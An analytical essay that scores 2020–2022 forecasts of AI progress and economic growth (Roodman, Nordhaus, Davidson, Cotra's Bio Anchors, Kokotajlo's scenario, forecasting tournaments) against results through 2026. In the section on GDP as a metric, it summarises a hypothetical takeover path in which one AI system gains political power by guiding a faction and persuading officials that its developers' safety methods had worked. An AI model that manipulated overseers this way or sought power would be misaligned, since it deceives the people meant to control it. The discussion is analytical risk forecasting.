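Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was "plausible but far from certain", and that stagnation was plausible too, because slower population growth means fewer new researchers. When he used Roodman's model to estimate the first year of growth above 30%, the median was 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. He didn't trust the model for the period after 1900, because it assumes that more output still produces more people. For the near future he gave more weight to the steady trend, so his report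 implied ordinary growth for 2021 to 2026.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2021), a Nobel laureate at Yale, asked whether information technology was about to set off explosive growth. He had been circulating the paper since 2015. In a January draft (Nordhaus 2017), he defined the singularity as the point at which growth passes 20% a year, which is close to Cotra's threshold for transformative AI.

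In his model, firms produce things with labour and "information capital", which mostly means computers and software. The growth of output is

c × (growth in the quality of capital + growth in its quantity) + (1 − c) × growth in labour

where c is the weight of capital in production. Computers keep improving, so the outcome depends on what happens to c. That depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily firms can replace labour with capital. If it is below one, labour becomes the bottleneck, c falls towards zero, and further progress in computing eventually makes no difference to the economy. If it is above one, c rises towards one, and the economy increasingly consists of information capital producing more of itself.

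When Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth became explosive after about 70 years. Workers' share of income became tiny, but total income grew so fast that by year 80 wages were rising by 200% a year.

He then checked American data for signs that this was happening.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found in the 2017 draft | Result |
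|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above one | Too close to one to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth accelerating | 1.0% a year in 2000–2014, well below its 1950s peak | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Capital falling slowly relative to output since 1960 | Negative |
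| Information capital making up more of all capital | Rising, though the share of computers had recently fallen | Positive |
| Hidden productivity gains showing up outside the technology industry | No broad surge | Negative |

Nordhaus projected the trends forward to turn the positive results into dates. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share of income passes 80%. If that share kept rising at its recent pace, this would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend in information capital gave a date more than a century away. He therefore concluded that the singularity was not near.

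Nordhaus called projecting trends like this "clearly a primitive exercise". It may also give dates that are too late, because he extended recent rates of change even though his own model predicts acceleration. The tests are also slow, since at half a percentage point a year, capital's share would have risen by only about three points between 2021 and 2026.

Nordhaus and Roodman published within a year of each other and both used the history of growth, but they reached almost opposite conclusions. In *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of Nordhaus's paper, one commenter found neither method fully convincing, because Nordhaus relied on fairly little data from a short period and Roodman ignored the tendency of slow periods to persist. The commenter thought this tendency should delay Roodman's date by at least 20 to 40 years. On the economic evidence alone, the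 commenter would probably have put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%.

### A prior that ignores current AI

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Davidson estimated when general AI might arrive without using economic growth. He defined general AI as programs that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since learned only how much effort was going into the field and that it hadn't yet produced general AI. He asked what probabilities this person should give to its arrival in later years.

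The simplest version treats each year of research as a trial that could succeed. Suppose the chance of success in the first year was 1 in N. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (N + n / v)

where v determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson usually set v to 1. The most important input is N, which he estimated from such things as how long other ambitious research programmes had taken. He listed 11 successful ones, with a median duration of 75 years. He favoured an N between 100 and 1,000, with a central value of 300, and considered all his arguments for this range fairly weak.

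By the end of 2020, AI research had failed 64 times on this count, so with N at 300 the chance of success in 2021 was 1 in 364. If 2026 also ends without general AI, there will have been six more failures, and the chance for 2027 will be 1 in 370.

| First-year chance | Chance for 2021 | Chance for 2027 | Chance by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | Chance by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
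| 1 in 2 | 1.52% | 1.39% | 19.8% | 12.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.61% | 0.59% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.27% | 0.27% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.09% | 0.09% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Davidson rejected the formula in the top row, a standard one for someone who knows nothing, because it implies a 91% chance that researchers would have built general AI within ten years of starting. In the other rows, six more years of failure barely change the yearly chance, so the chance by 2036 falls mainly because fewer years are left.

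He also tried counting trials by researchers' working years, or by increases in computing power, instead of by calendar years. Both were growing quickly, so he expected many more trials in the coming decade, and his central estimates for 2036 rose to 8% and 15% respectively. He then combined the three versions, allowed a 10% chance that general AI is impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

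With N at 300 and calendar years as trials, the model gave a 98.4% chance that 2021 to 2026 would pass without general AI. That outcome would fit the prediction, but a model with N at 1,000 would have given it a 99.4% chance, so we would learn almost nothing about which model is better.

Davidson's model leaves out how close current AI is to general intelligence. Davidson listed this as a weakness that made the near-term probabilities too high, because the best AI of 2021 was so far from that goal. Five years later, the same omission probably makes them too low. The version that counts computing power treats the huge training runs since 2021 only as failures, which lower the chance that the next increase will succeed. ChatGPT has no effect on the model, because its hypothetical forecaster is isolated from news of AI progress. Davidson acknowledged this and intended the result as a starting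 point to be adjusted for other evidence. A reader who still gives an 8% chance of general intelligence by 2036 is ignoring most of the relevant evidence.

### Growth since 2021

World output grew by about 6% in 2021 as the economy recovered from the pandemic, and has grown by roughly 3% a year since. Roodman's trend line implies growth of about 7% in 2021 and 9% in 2026. On that trend, output in 2026 would be almost 70% higher than in 2019, compared with 23% higher at a steady 3% a year.

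This is a clear miss for the trend line, but not for the whole model, which allows for long periods of slow growth. If we keep Roodman's constants and assume 3% growth from 2019 to 2026, output reaches about $90 trillion, and the date of the explosion moves about four years later, to the early 2050s. Each year of ordinary growth delays the date by roughly half a year. Someone could therefore keep using the model for decades as its predicted date receded, which is a good reason to trust it less than its close fit to history suggests.

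The GDP figures are broadly consistent with all the other forecasts. Davidson and Nordhaus expected ordinary growth in the near term, and Bio Anchors gave only a small chance of transformative AI this early. Kokotajlo's scenario also has no acceleration by 2026. Suppose one forecast gave a 99% chance of ordinary growth until 2026 and another gave 90%. Someone who trusted them equally in 2021 should now give the first a weight of 52%, up from 50%. The growth figures are therefore weak evidence about whether the scenario or the models reflected a better understanding of AI.

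Productivity figures don't help much in scoring the models either. American labour productivity has grown a little over 2% a year since 2023, somewhat faster than in the 2010s, but it grew at least as fast around 2000 and no singularity followed. Nordhaus had warned that faster productivity growth could have causes other than the one he was testing for.

Investment has changed far more, with technology companies now spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. This has probably increased computers' share of the capital stock, which was falling when Nordhaus examined it. On his fifth test, the economy seems to be moving towards a singularity faster than before. But even an extra $300 billion of investment in one year adds only about a quarter of a percentage point to growth in a world economy of over $110 trillion.

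### Would GDP move too late?

Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (posted 29 December 2020) that growth was the wrong thing to watch. He cared more about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he thought this could easily come years before growth accelerated.

Kokotajlo's argument is mainly about delays. AI would need certain abilities before it could speed up the world economy, and perhaps different ones before it could take control. Each outcome would then take some time. To accelerate growth, AI has to be cheap enough to do many people's jobs, and companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to gain political power if it were clever enough to guide a political faction.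 It might only need to persuade officials that its developers' safety methods had worked and that the critics were paranoid. There is no particular reason for the two processes to finish together. Kokotajlo accepted that growth might accelerate first.

Kokotajlo offered the European empires as a precedent. By 1700 Europeans controlled the oceans and most of the Americas, but on Roodman's graph world output was still following its old trend, and growth only really picked up around 1850. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* pointed to figures suggesting that growth had already begun to speed up by 1700, and preferred data for individual countries. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries was a better measure than world GDP, though he thought most of his argument still applied. He had already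 warned against relying heavily on the analogy.

Some people had told Kokotajlo that anyone who gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2032 must also give nearly a 50% chance to world growth of 8% a year by 2025. He disagreed. World growth in 2025 was ordinary, which is strong evidence against short timelines if those people were right, but very weak evidence if Kokotajlo was. He deserves credit for making the argument before the figures came in, but it also discounts evidence that would otherwise count against short timelines. Anyone who accepts it needs some other observation that could show the timelines to be wrong.

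Kokotajlo suggested using the market value of leading AI companies, which he considered a much better measure than GDP. It responds quickly, but share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors can be too optimistic, as they are in the 2026 chapter of his scenario.

Economists have good reasons to keep tracking output. One is that progress in computing has been a poor guide to economic growth. According to Nordhaus, the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, while American productivity growth rose until the 1950s and then slowed. A forecast based only on computing progress would have predicted an acceleration that did not happen. Output also reflects whatever is holding the technology back, such as a shortage of energy, materials or skilled workers, because, as Nordhaus put it, "the economy does not run on bits alone". And anyone who defines transformative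 AI by its effect on growth will eventually have to measure growth to know whether it has arrived.

Nordhaus hoped his tests would provide a "running scoreboard" of whether the economy was stagnating or accelerating. In the opening of the published paper, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces, he called his conclusion tentative and suggested that the tests could give early warning. This partly answers Kokotajlo, since capital's share of income could start to climb well before growth reached 20%. But the warning depends on AI spreading through the economy. If one very expensive system gained political influence while most companies were still working out how to use cheaper related systems, none of the six tests would detect it.

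## Where the scenario and the models forecast the same thing, which was closer?

Kokotajlo came somewhat closer than Cotra on algorithmic progress, which both badly underestimated. Cotra was probably closer on the size of the largest training run in 2025. Neither result is strong evidence about whether scenarios or models forecast better, because Kokotajlo took most of his numbers from Cotra's model and then adjusted them.

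### How much of the story came from the model

In the 2025 chapter of *What 2026 looks like*, compute has become ten times cheaper and training methods ten times more efficient since 2020. Kokotajlo got both figures by speeding up Cotra's forecasts by about 50%.

His figures roughly match progress 50% faster than Cotra forecast. She had the price of compute halving every 2.5 years, which makes it 4 times cheaper after five years. Progress 50% faster would make it 8 times cheaper, close to his figure of ten. Her halving times for algorithms ranged from 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, for a five-year gain of 2.7x to 5.7x. Progress 50% faster would raise that to between 4x and 13x, so his tenfold gain is towards the top of the range.

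He also thought that everyone's timelines should come from some variation on Cotra's framework, and he later described trends and models as the skeleton of his story. In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue held after both forecasts, he and Cotra were still using the same kind of compute-centric model. Scoring one forecast against the other is therefore somewhat like comparing two sets of inputs to the same model. A story by someone who had never seen Bio Anchors would have been a much better test.

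He differed from Cotra more on spending. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* collects Cotra's explanations of her inputs. Cotra expected a $1 billion training run by 2025, which required spending to double about every six months. She thought this fitted the recent pace and the budgets of companies like Google. At that rate, the largest run would cost about $60 million in 2023 and $250 million in 2024.

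Kokotajlo said he expected less spending than Cotra did, but in his scenario companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run in 2023. They then stop training bigger models, so his spending falls below her forecast only later. His numbers also don't quite fit together. If compute gets ten times cheaper in five years, the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in his story would cost about $100 million in 2023. At Cotra's slower rate it would cost about $220 million, which better matches "hundreds of millions". He may not have checked his compute figure against his spending figure.

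A spreadsheet makes this kind of slip harder, but only for the numbers in it. Cotra also wrote that it seemed "quite likely" that there would be a training run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020, and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. Both figures are about five times higher than her own path. At her prices, PaLM would have cost about $14 million in 2022. These two guesses were probably wrong, though some company may have trained something much larger in secret.

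### The disagreement about 10³⁵ FLOP

Kokotajlo's big disagreement with Cotra was about how much compute transformative AI would need. Cotra had asked how much compute it would take to build transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Five months before publishing the scenario, Kokotajlo asked a different question in *Fun with +12 OOMs (orders of magnitude) of Compute* (Kokotajlo, 2021). He asked what researchers could have built by 2020 if computers had suddenly become a trillion times faster in 2016, so that the largest projects in 2020 were using 10³⁵ FLOP instead of 10²³.

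He suggested five projects:

- OmegaStar is a version of DeepMind's StarCraft program enlarged to the size of a human brain. It trains on 30,000 video games, learns to predict text, images and video from the internet, and talks to billions of people.
- Amp(GPT-7) is a language model with over 500,000 times as many parameters as GPT-3. Researchers build 50,000 bureaucracies out of calls to it, keep the ones that perform best, and repeat this for 50,000 generations.
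- Crystal Nights simulates evolution in a virtual world. By Cotra's estimate this would take 10⁴¹ FLOP, so researchers would have to be a million times more efficient than nature, for example by breeding directly for intelligence.
- Skunkworks designs machines by trying out huge numbers of variations in very detailed simulations.
- Neuromorph simulates a brain based on a rough scan, at 10²⁵ FLOP for each simulated year, and adjusts the details over ten billion attempts.

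Kokotajlo put the chance that this much compute would have produced transformative AI by the end of 2020 at 90%. Going only by his own reasoning, he would have said 99%, which he called "obviously overconfident". Cotra's distribution has its median at roughly 10³⁵ FLOP, so her answer was about 50%. Kokotajlo thought this disagreement affected the forecast date, while his other complaints about her report hardly did. He estimated that somebody who answered 80% and agreed with her about everything else should have a median of around 2040 instead of 2050.

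I find the reversed question useful, because a sceptic has to name what would still be missing.

 

Kokotajlo's confidence comes largely from being unable to imagine all five projects failing, which is a weakness in the argument because they could easily fail together. If intelligence needs some ingredient that nobody in 2020 knew how to search for, more compute might not make any of them work. His 90% is as much an informal guess as the weights Cotra gave her anchors.

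The post also contains much of the later story. In it, OmegaStar learns from games and from keeping chatbot users engaged, and Amp(GPT-7) leaves notes for its future self. The scenario's accurate prediction about written reasoning and its mistaken one about video games therefore both came from an argument over one input to Cotra's model.

### The forecasts side by side

Companies rarely disclose the size of their training runs, so the outcome figures are less precise than the forecasts. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives Epoch AI's estimate that physical training compute grew 3.6x a year. At that rate, compute would reach 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 and 1.9 × 10²⁶ in 2025 if growth is projected from GPT-3 in 2020, or 3 × 10²⁵ and 1.2 × 10²⁶ if it is projected from PaLM in 2022. Public estimates for the largest models of 2025, such as xAI's Grok 3, are higher, at several times 10²⁶.

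The table gives each forecast's error in orders of magnitude, so 0.3 is a factor of two and 1 is a factor of ten. The model's figures are Cotra's, with a single halving time of 2.5 years in place of her range for algorithmic progress.

| Quantity | Story | Model | Outcome (estimated) | Story's miss | Model's miss | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run in 2024, FLOP | 5 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 3–5 × 10²⁵ | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | Story, slightly |
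| Largest run in 2025, FLOP | 5 × 10²⁵ (implied) | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1.2–5 × 10²⁶ | 0.4–1.0 | 0–0.5 | Model, probably |
| Cost of the largest run in 2025 | Hundreds of millions (implied) | $1 billion | About $600 million | 0.1–0.5 | 0.2 | Neither |
| Gain in FLOP per dollar, 2020–2025 | 10x | 4x | About 5x | 0.3 | 0.1 | Unclear |
| Algorithmic gain, 2020–2025 | 10x | 4x | About 243x | 1.4 | 1.8 | Story |
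| Effective compute of the largest run in 2025, FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | About 5 × 10²⁸ | 2.0 | 1.5 | Model |
| Effect on world growth by 2026 | None visible | Very unlikely | None visible so far | – | – | Neither |
| Headline date | About 2029 (recalled later) | 2052 | Open | – | – | Open |

Both forecasts for the largest run in 2024 were good. Kokotajlo's was slightly better, but the difference is smaller than the uncertainty about what companies actually trained. His story gives no new figure for 2025, though his remark about bigger models going out of fashion suggests that the 2024 record still stands. If so, his forecast was too low, and Cotra's is closer as long as the true figure is above 1.4 × 10²⁶, which it probably is. This is the only row where the error came from the story's own logic rather than a borrowed input. Kokotajlo expected companies to pause after a very expensive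 generation of models, but they kept going.

The cost figure assumes that the largest run cost $100 million in 2023 and that spending then grew 2.5x a year. Some published costs may include more than the final run. Cotra thought a whole project could cost 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for its final training run, so the true figure for 2025 may be well under $600 million. Her conservative forecast was $300 million. In 2022, after technology shares fell, she wrote that a billion-dollar run by 2025 seemed a little less likely.

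On hardware, which forecast was closer depends on what counts as the price in 2020. If performance per dollar improved 1.4x a year, the five-year gain is 5.4x and Cotra was slightly closer. But in 2022 she raised her forecast for 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. She had based the original on Nvidia's V100 chip, and its successor, the A100, was two to three times better value. Developers were also getting more out of each chip, and large companies paid only a half or a third of the rental price she had used.

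The discount for large companies corrects her starting point, so it doesn't count as progress. Without it, her revised forecast implies a gain of about 13x to 19x since 2020, which would make Kokotajlo's tenfold gain the better forecast. Hadshar reports that Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 had already overtaken even the revised figure. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 2.5, and different ways of measuring the outcome give results that differ by about that much or more.

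Both expected no visible effect on world growth by now, so growth can't show which was closer. They differed slightly on how companies would fund training. Cotra thought there was enough excitement about deep learning for several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run that produced only "very modest value-added". In Kokotajlo's story, revenue covers the cost within about a year, and OpenAI's 2023 revenue supports this. Cotra wasn't wrong, though, because she had said only that companies wouldn't need the revenue.

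### Algorithms, where both were far too low

If algorithms improved 3x a year, the gain over five years is 3⁵, or 243x. Kokotajlo's tenfold gain is too low by a factor of 24, or about 1.4 orders of magnitude. A halving every 2.5 years gives a gain of 4x, which is too low by a factor of 61, or 1.8 orders of magnitude. The error is 1.6 orders of magnitude with Cotra's fastest halving time, 2 years, and almost 2 with her slowest, 3.5 years.

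The 3x is itself uncertain, since measured progress varies about tenfold from task to task. Two slower estimates give a rather different picture of how badly the forecasters did:

| Assumed rate of progress | Gain over five years | Story's miss | Model's miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 16 months (the AlexNet study Cotra used) | 13x | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Halving every 9 months (Epoch AI's estimate of December 2022) | 102x | 1.0 | 1.4 |
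| 3x a year | 243x | 1.4 | 1.8 |

If the true gain is above 10x, Kokotajlo's forecast is closer by 0.4 orders of magnitude, the distance between Cotra's 4x and his 10x, however large the gain. Cotra's is closer only if the gain was below about 6x, or 1.45x a year. Kokotajlo was therefore very probably closer, but on the higher estimates both forecasts were too low by much more than the difference between them. He had started from her number and raised it, but not nearly enough.

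Kokotajlo and Cotra were also forecasting slightly different things. Kokotajlo meant the compute needed to train a giant model, and he credited the savings to better selection of training data. Cotra meant the compute needed to train a transformative model, which she expected to fall more slowly than the compute needed to match a benchmark. Nobody can measure the fall she forecast, because nobody has trained such a model. Her 4x may have been about right for transformative AI while language models improved far faster. But a reader who accepts this defence can't also use the 243x to bring her date forward.

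A training run that cost a billion dollars in 2020 would cost about $60 million in 2025 at Cotra's rates, compared with $10 million in Kokotajlo's story. With a 5.4x gain in hardware and a 243x gain in algorithms, it would cost about $760,000.

### Less compute, but an earlier date

The row for effective compute gives the size of the largest training run of 2025 multiplied by the algorithmic gain since 2020. Cotra's figures give 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP and Kokotajlo's give 5 × 10²⁶, about a third as much. The actual result was around 5 × 10²⁸, assuming the largest run was 2 × 10²⁶. Kokotajlo was closer on algorithms, but he forecast a plateau in the size of training runs, which left his combined figure further off than Cotra's.

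So the forecaster with the much earlier date expected considerably less effective compute in 2025, but he also expected faster progress, which would raise his compute forecast relative to hers in later years. Suppose transformative AI needs 10³⁵ FLOP, Cotra's median, and spending doubles every two years after 2025. If hardware and algorithms keep improving at the rates in the table, her numbers reach 10³⁵ in about 2045 and his in about 2040. (Her full model gives a later date, partly because it limits how much algorithms can improve.) Faster progress therefore accounts for about five years of the gap between their dates, and most of the rest must come from their different estimates of how much compute transformative AI needs.

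His answer of 90% allows a rough estimate of the requirement he had in mind. He reckoned that going from 50% to 80% brings the date forward by ten years. If his distribution is a bell curve as wide as Cotra's, going to 90% brings it forward by about fifteen. At her growth rate, fifteen years adds six orders of magnitude, so his median requirement would be around 10²⁹ FLOP. With his own growth rates, the largest run reaches that level in 2029, the median year he later recalled. These numbers are too rough to expect so close a match, but the calculation shows how one input could produce nearly the whole disagreement.

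If algorithms improved 3x a year, the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁹ effective FLOP in 2025 or 2026, yet the world economy is still growing at its usual rate. Half of his distribution lies above that level, compared with about 90% of Cotra's, so the evidence favours her distribution over his by a little less than two to one. It would count for less if somebody has already trained a transformative model and the economy hasn't had time to respond. It would count for almost nothing if algorithms improved only as fast as in the AlexNet study, because the largest run of 2025 would then have been well short of 10²⁹.

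A better test will come when the largest run reaches 10³⁵ effective FLOP. That would be in about 2031 if growth continues at 10.7x a year, but it could be well into the 2030s if growth slows. Cotra gave a 50% chance that this much compute would be enough, and Kokotajlo gave 90%. The result will favour Cotra by five to one if it isn't enough, and Kokotajlo by only 1.8 to one if it is.

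## How did other forecasts and stories from 2020 to 2022 fare?

Most people who made numerical forecasts of language-model progress in 2021 and 2022 expected too little, and far too little in mathematics. Kokotajlo's scenario looks good beside those forecasts. It is much harder to compare with other stories from 2021, because hardly any of them contain dated claims that can be checked yet.

### Contest mathematics and exam questions

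In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Entrants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

Two of the benchmarks test language models. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, with no answers to choose from. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two test computer vision. Adversarial CIFAR-10 requires a system to identify objects in small images altered to fool it, and Something Something v2 requires it to recognize actions in short videos.

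*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first set of forecasts with the results, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports the 2023 result for MATH. The last MATH figure comes from a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), which resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025.

| Benchmark and date | Median forecast in 2021 | Result |
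|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MATH, June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| MATH, June 2025 | 52% | At least 94.8% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2, June 2022 | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10, June 2022 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters' probability distributions were also wrong, with the 2022 results for MATH and MMLU both falling in the far tail. According to Ajeya Cotra's *Language models surprised us* (2023), the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would score above 20% on MATH.

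Hypermind's software was partly to blame, because it limited how wide a distribution a forecaster could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that without this limit his 90% interval for MMLU would have included the result. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

Steinhardt had also paid the Samotsvety team about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast, which they made with software that had no such limit. They gave roughly a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% in 2026, a level the record reached in 2022.

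Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the contest's forecasters. Their prediction of 52% on MATH by 2025 seemed surprisingly high to him, and he wasn't sure his own range would have reached 50%. He thought most machine-learning researchers would have done worse still, although he had no recorded predictions from them. At least one person had told his group that MATH was a pointless dataset because models were so far from solving it.

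The size of the first-year error on MATH was partly due to timing. The winning result came from a single paper, on a model called Minerva, which appeared within a day of the deadline. The best published score before that was about 7%, so if the contest had closed two days earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been a little too high. But the forecast for 2023 was also less than a third of the actual score, and a small change of deadline would not have fixed that error.

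The history of earlier benchmarks was available in 2021 and gave forecasters a good reason to use a wider distribution for MATH scores. One reader of Steinhardt's first review pointed to LAMBADA, an older language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction. The reader thought that, with so few results available for MATH, forecasters should have given more than a 5% chance to a score as high as 80%, but admitted to saying this with hindsight.

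### Extrapolating from text prediction

Lukas Finnveden tried to get from the smooth improvement in text prediction to more useful abilities. His *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) uses the results OpenAI had published for eight models of different sizes, the largest of which was GPT-3. He compared each model's error in predicting text with its performance on several benchmarks. To put the benchmarks on one scale, he measured how far a model had got from random guessing to a perfect score:

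normalized performance = (score − random score) / (maximum score − random score)

MMLU has four options per question, so random guessing scores 25%. On this scale, GPT-3's 44% would count as 0.25 and the 68% score from June 2022 as 0.57.

On most of the benchmarks, performance rose smoothly as prediction error fell, with arithmetic among the exceptions. Finnveden could therefore use the scaling laws published earlier that year to estimate how well a much larger model would do.

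Finnveden's curves give a score for each level of prediction error but no dates, so on their own they can't be too slow or too fast. To get a date from them, a forecaster also has to predict how quickly companies will scale up their models and how much methods will improve. Finnveden (2023) later collected the original post and two follow-ups, in which he added PaLM, PaLM 2 and GPT-4 to his graphs. The comparison had become harder by then because DeepMind had published new scaling formulas based on its Chinchilla model. In the discussion of *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden said it wasn't obvious how to translate his projections to them. If a new model missed his curve, the reason might be the benchmark or how researchers had measured prediction error.

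Epoch AI tested the general approach in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), using 36 model sizes from 11 model families. Extrapolations to ten times as much compute were off by about 6 percentage points on average. The crowd's forecasts for MATH were much less accurate, but the comparison isn't fair because Epoch AI knew how much compute each model had used, while the 2021 forecasters had to guess what companies would build.

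Extrapolating from model size probably wouldn't have helped forecasters predict scores on MATH. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", the paper that introduced the benchmark, found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and concluded that substantial progress would require better algorithms. Anyone who had extended that 2021 trend would have predicted lower scores than the contest's forecasters did. Minerva improved on earlier models partly because its developers had trained it further on a large amount of mathematical text.

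An October 2021 post written for Metaculus's journal, *Forecasting progress in language models*, used a simpler method. It starts from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who estimated in the early 1950s that English text carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character. A model that predicted English perfectly would have an average error equal to the true figure. Researchers usually report this error as **perplexity**:

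perplexity = 2^H

where H is the average number of bits of surprise per word. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely words. GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5 on a standard collection of text, or about 4.4 bits per word. With an average of 5.6 characters per word, that is 0.78 bits per character, already well below Shannon's upper estimate.

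The writer fitted a straight line to the record scores on each of several benchmarks and worked out when each line would reach 0.6 bits per character. The median date was June 2022 and the mean was December 2024, though one benchmark gave 2034. Using thresholds between 0.4 and 0.8 moved the dates by a few years at most. The writer therefore expected a human-level language model in the mid-2020s, but was very uncertain, and would have been surprised if a better analysis had moved the date by more than 20 years.

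Read loosely, this was one of the better forecasts of 2021, because chatbots that write fluent, useful text on almost any subject arrived at about the right time. The literal forecast is harder to score because the post defines "human-level" by how well a model predicts text, and as the writer acknowledged, a model that predicted text perfectly would be far better at it than any person. We also can't infer from the forecast which abilities a model will have at a given perplexity, so someone could have extended the line correctly without expecting models to go from 7% to 50% on MATH in 18 months.

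Forecasts of perplexity itself were very good. In early 2021, Metaculus users predicted what the best scores on two text-prediction benchmarks would be in February 2023. They predicted 15.5 on Metaculus' question about WikiText-103 (2021) and 21 on Metaculus' question about One Billion Word (2021), and the results were 14.8 and 20.25. Lower is better, so both forecasts underestimated progress, but by less than 0.07 bits per word. However, both questions excluded models trained on extra data, the kind that was about to drive progress elsewhere.

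### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a better test of expert opinion because it was larger and asked about more than AI. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with exceptional records on general forecasting questions. Over four months in 2022, they made forecasts, tried to persuade one another and revised their answers. The last forecasts date from 31 October, a month before ChatGPT was released.

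By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI progress that actually occurred:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
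| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters predicted slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. The outcomes all depended on the same advances in language models, so they are better counted as a single observation, which favours the experts by between two and four to one. Multiplying the ratios in the four rows gives about 65 to one, which overstates the evidence because it treats the outcomes as independent.

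Some superforecasters seem to have missed recent news as well. In the first round, which most of them finished around July 2022, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, even though Minerva had just scored 50.3%. Steinhardt thought the figure was low because they had failed to predict Minerva, and that the experts might have done better simply because they heard about it in time.

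The tournament's forecasts of spending were even further off. Cotra reports that both groups thought the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only about $100–180 million. At least one company had already spent over $100 million by 2023. In a comment under her post, Finnveden noted that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion, which made their forecasts less accurate. The arguments for low figures included that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that large companies were cutting costs, and that better algorithms and cheaper compute would offset the growth in model size.

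The participants' underestimate of AI progress seems to have been specific to that field, because they overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The participants also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

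Across all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The participants' median forecast did much better than a typical individual, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula, but it didn't beat the trend formula.

This is weaker support for trend extrapolation in AI than it seems. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and formulas do well on those. In Steinhardt's contest, the crowd predicted language-model benchmarks badly but still did better than a formula that assumed no change. The crowd was off by 38 points on MATH in June 2022, compared with about 43 for the formula, and by 11 points on MMLU, compared with 24.

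The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, despite the experts' advantage on AI benchmarks. Participants who did well on these short-range questions didn't differ noticeably from those who did badly in their views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

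### Was everyone too slow?

AI forecasters did not consistently underestimate progress. The contest's crowd overestimated progress on adversarial CIFAR-10. Machine-learning researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2016 overestimated progress in games and robotics but underestimated it in language and programming. They predicted that AI would first write Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort in about 2026, but it did so in 2021.

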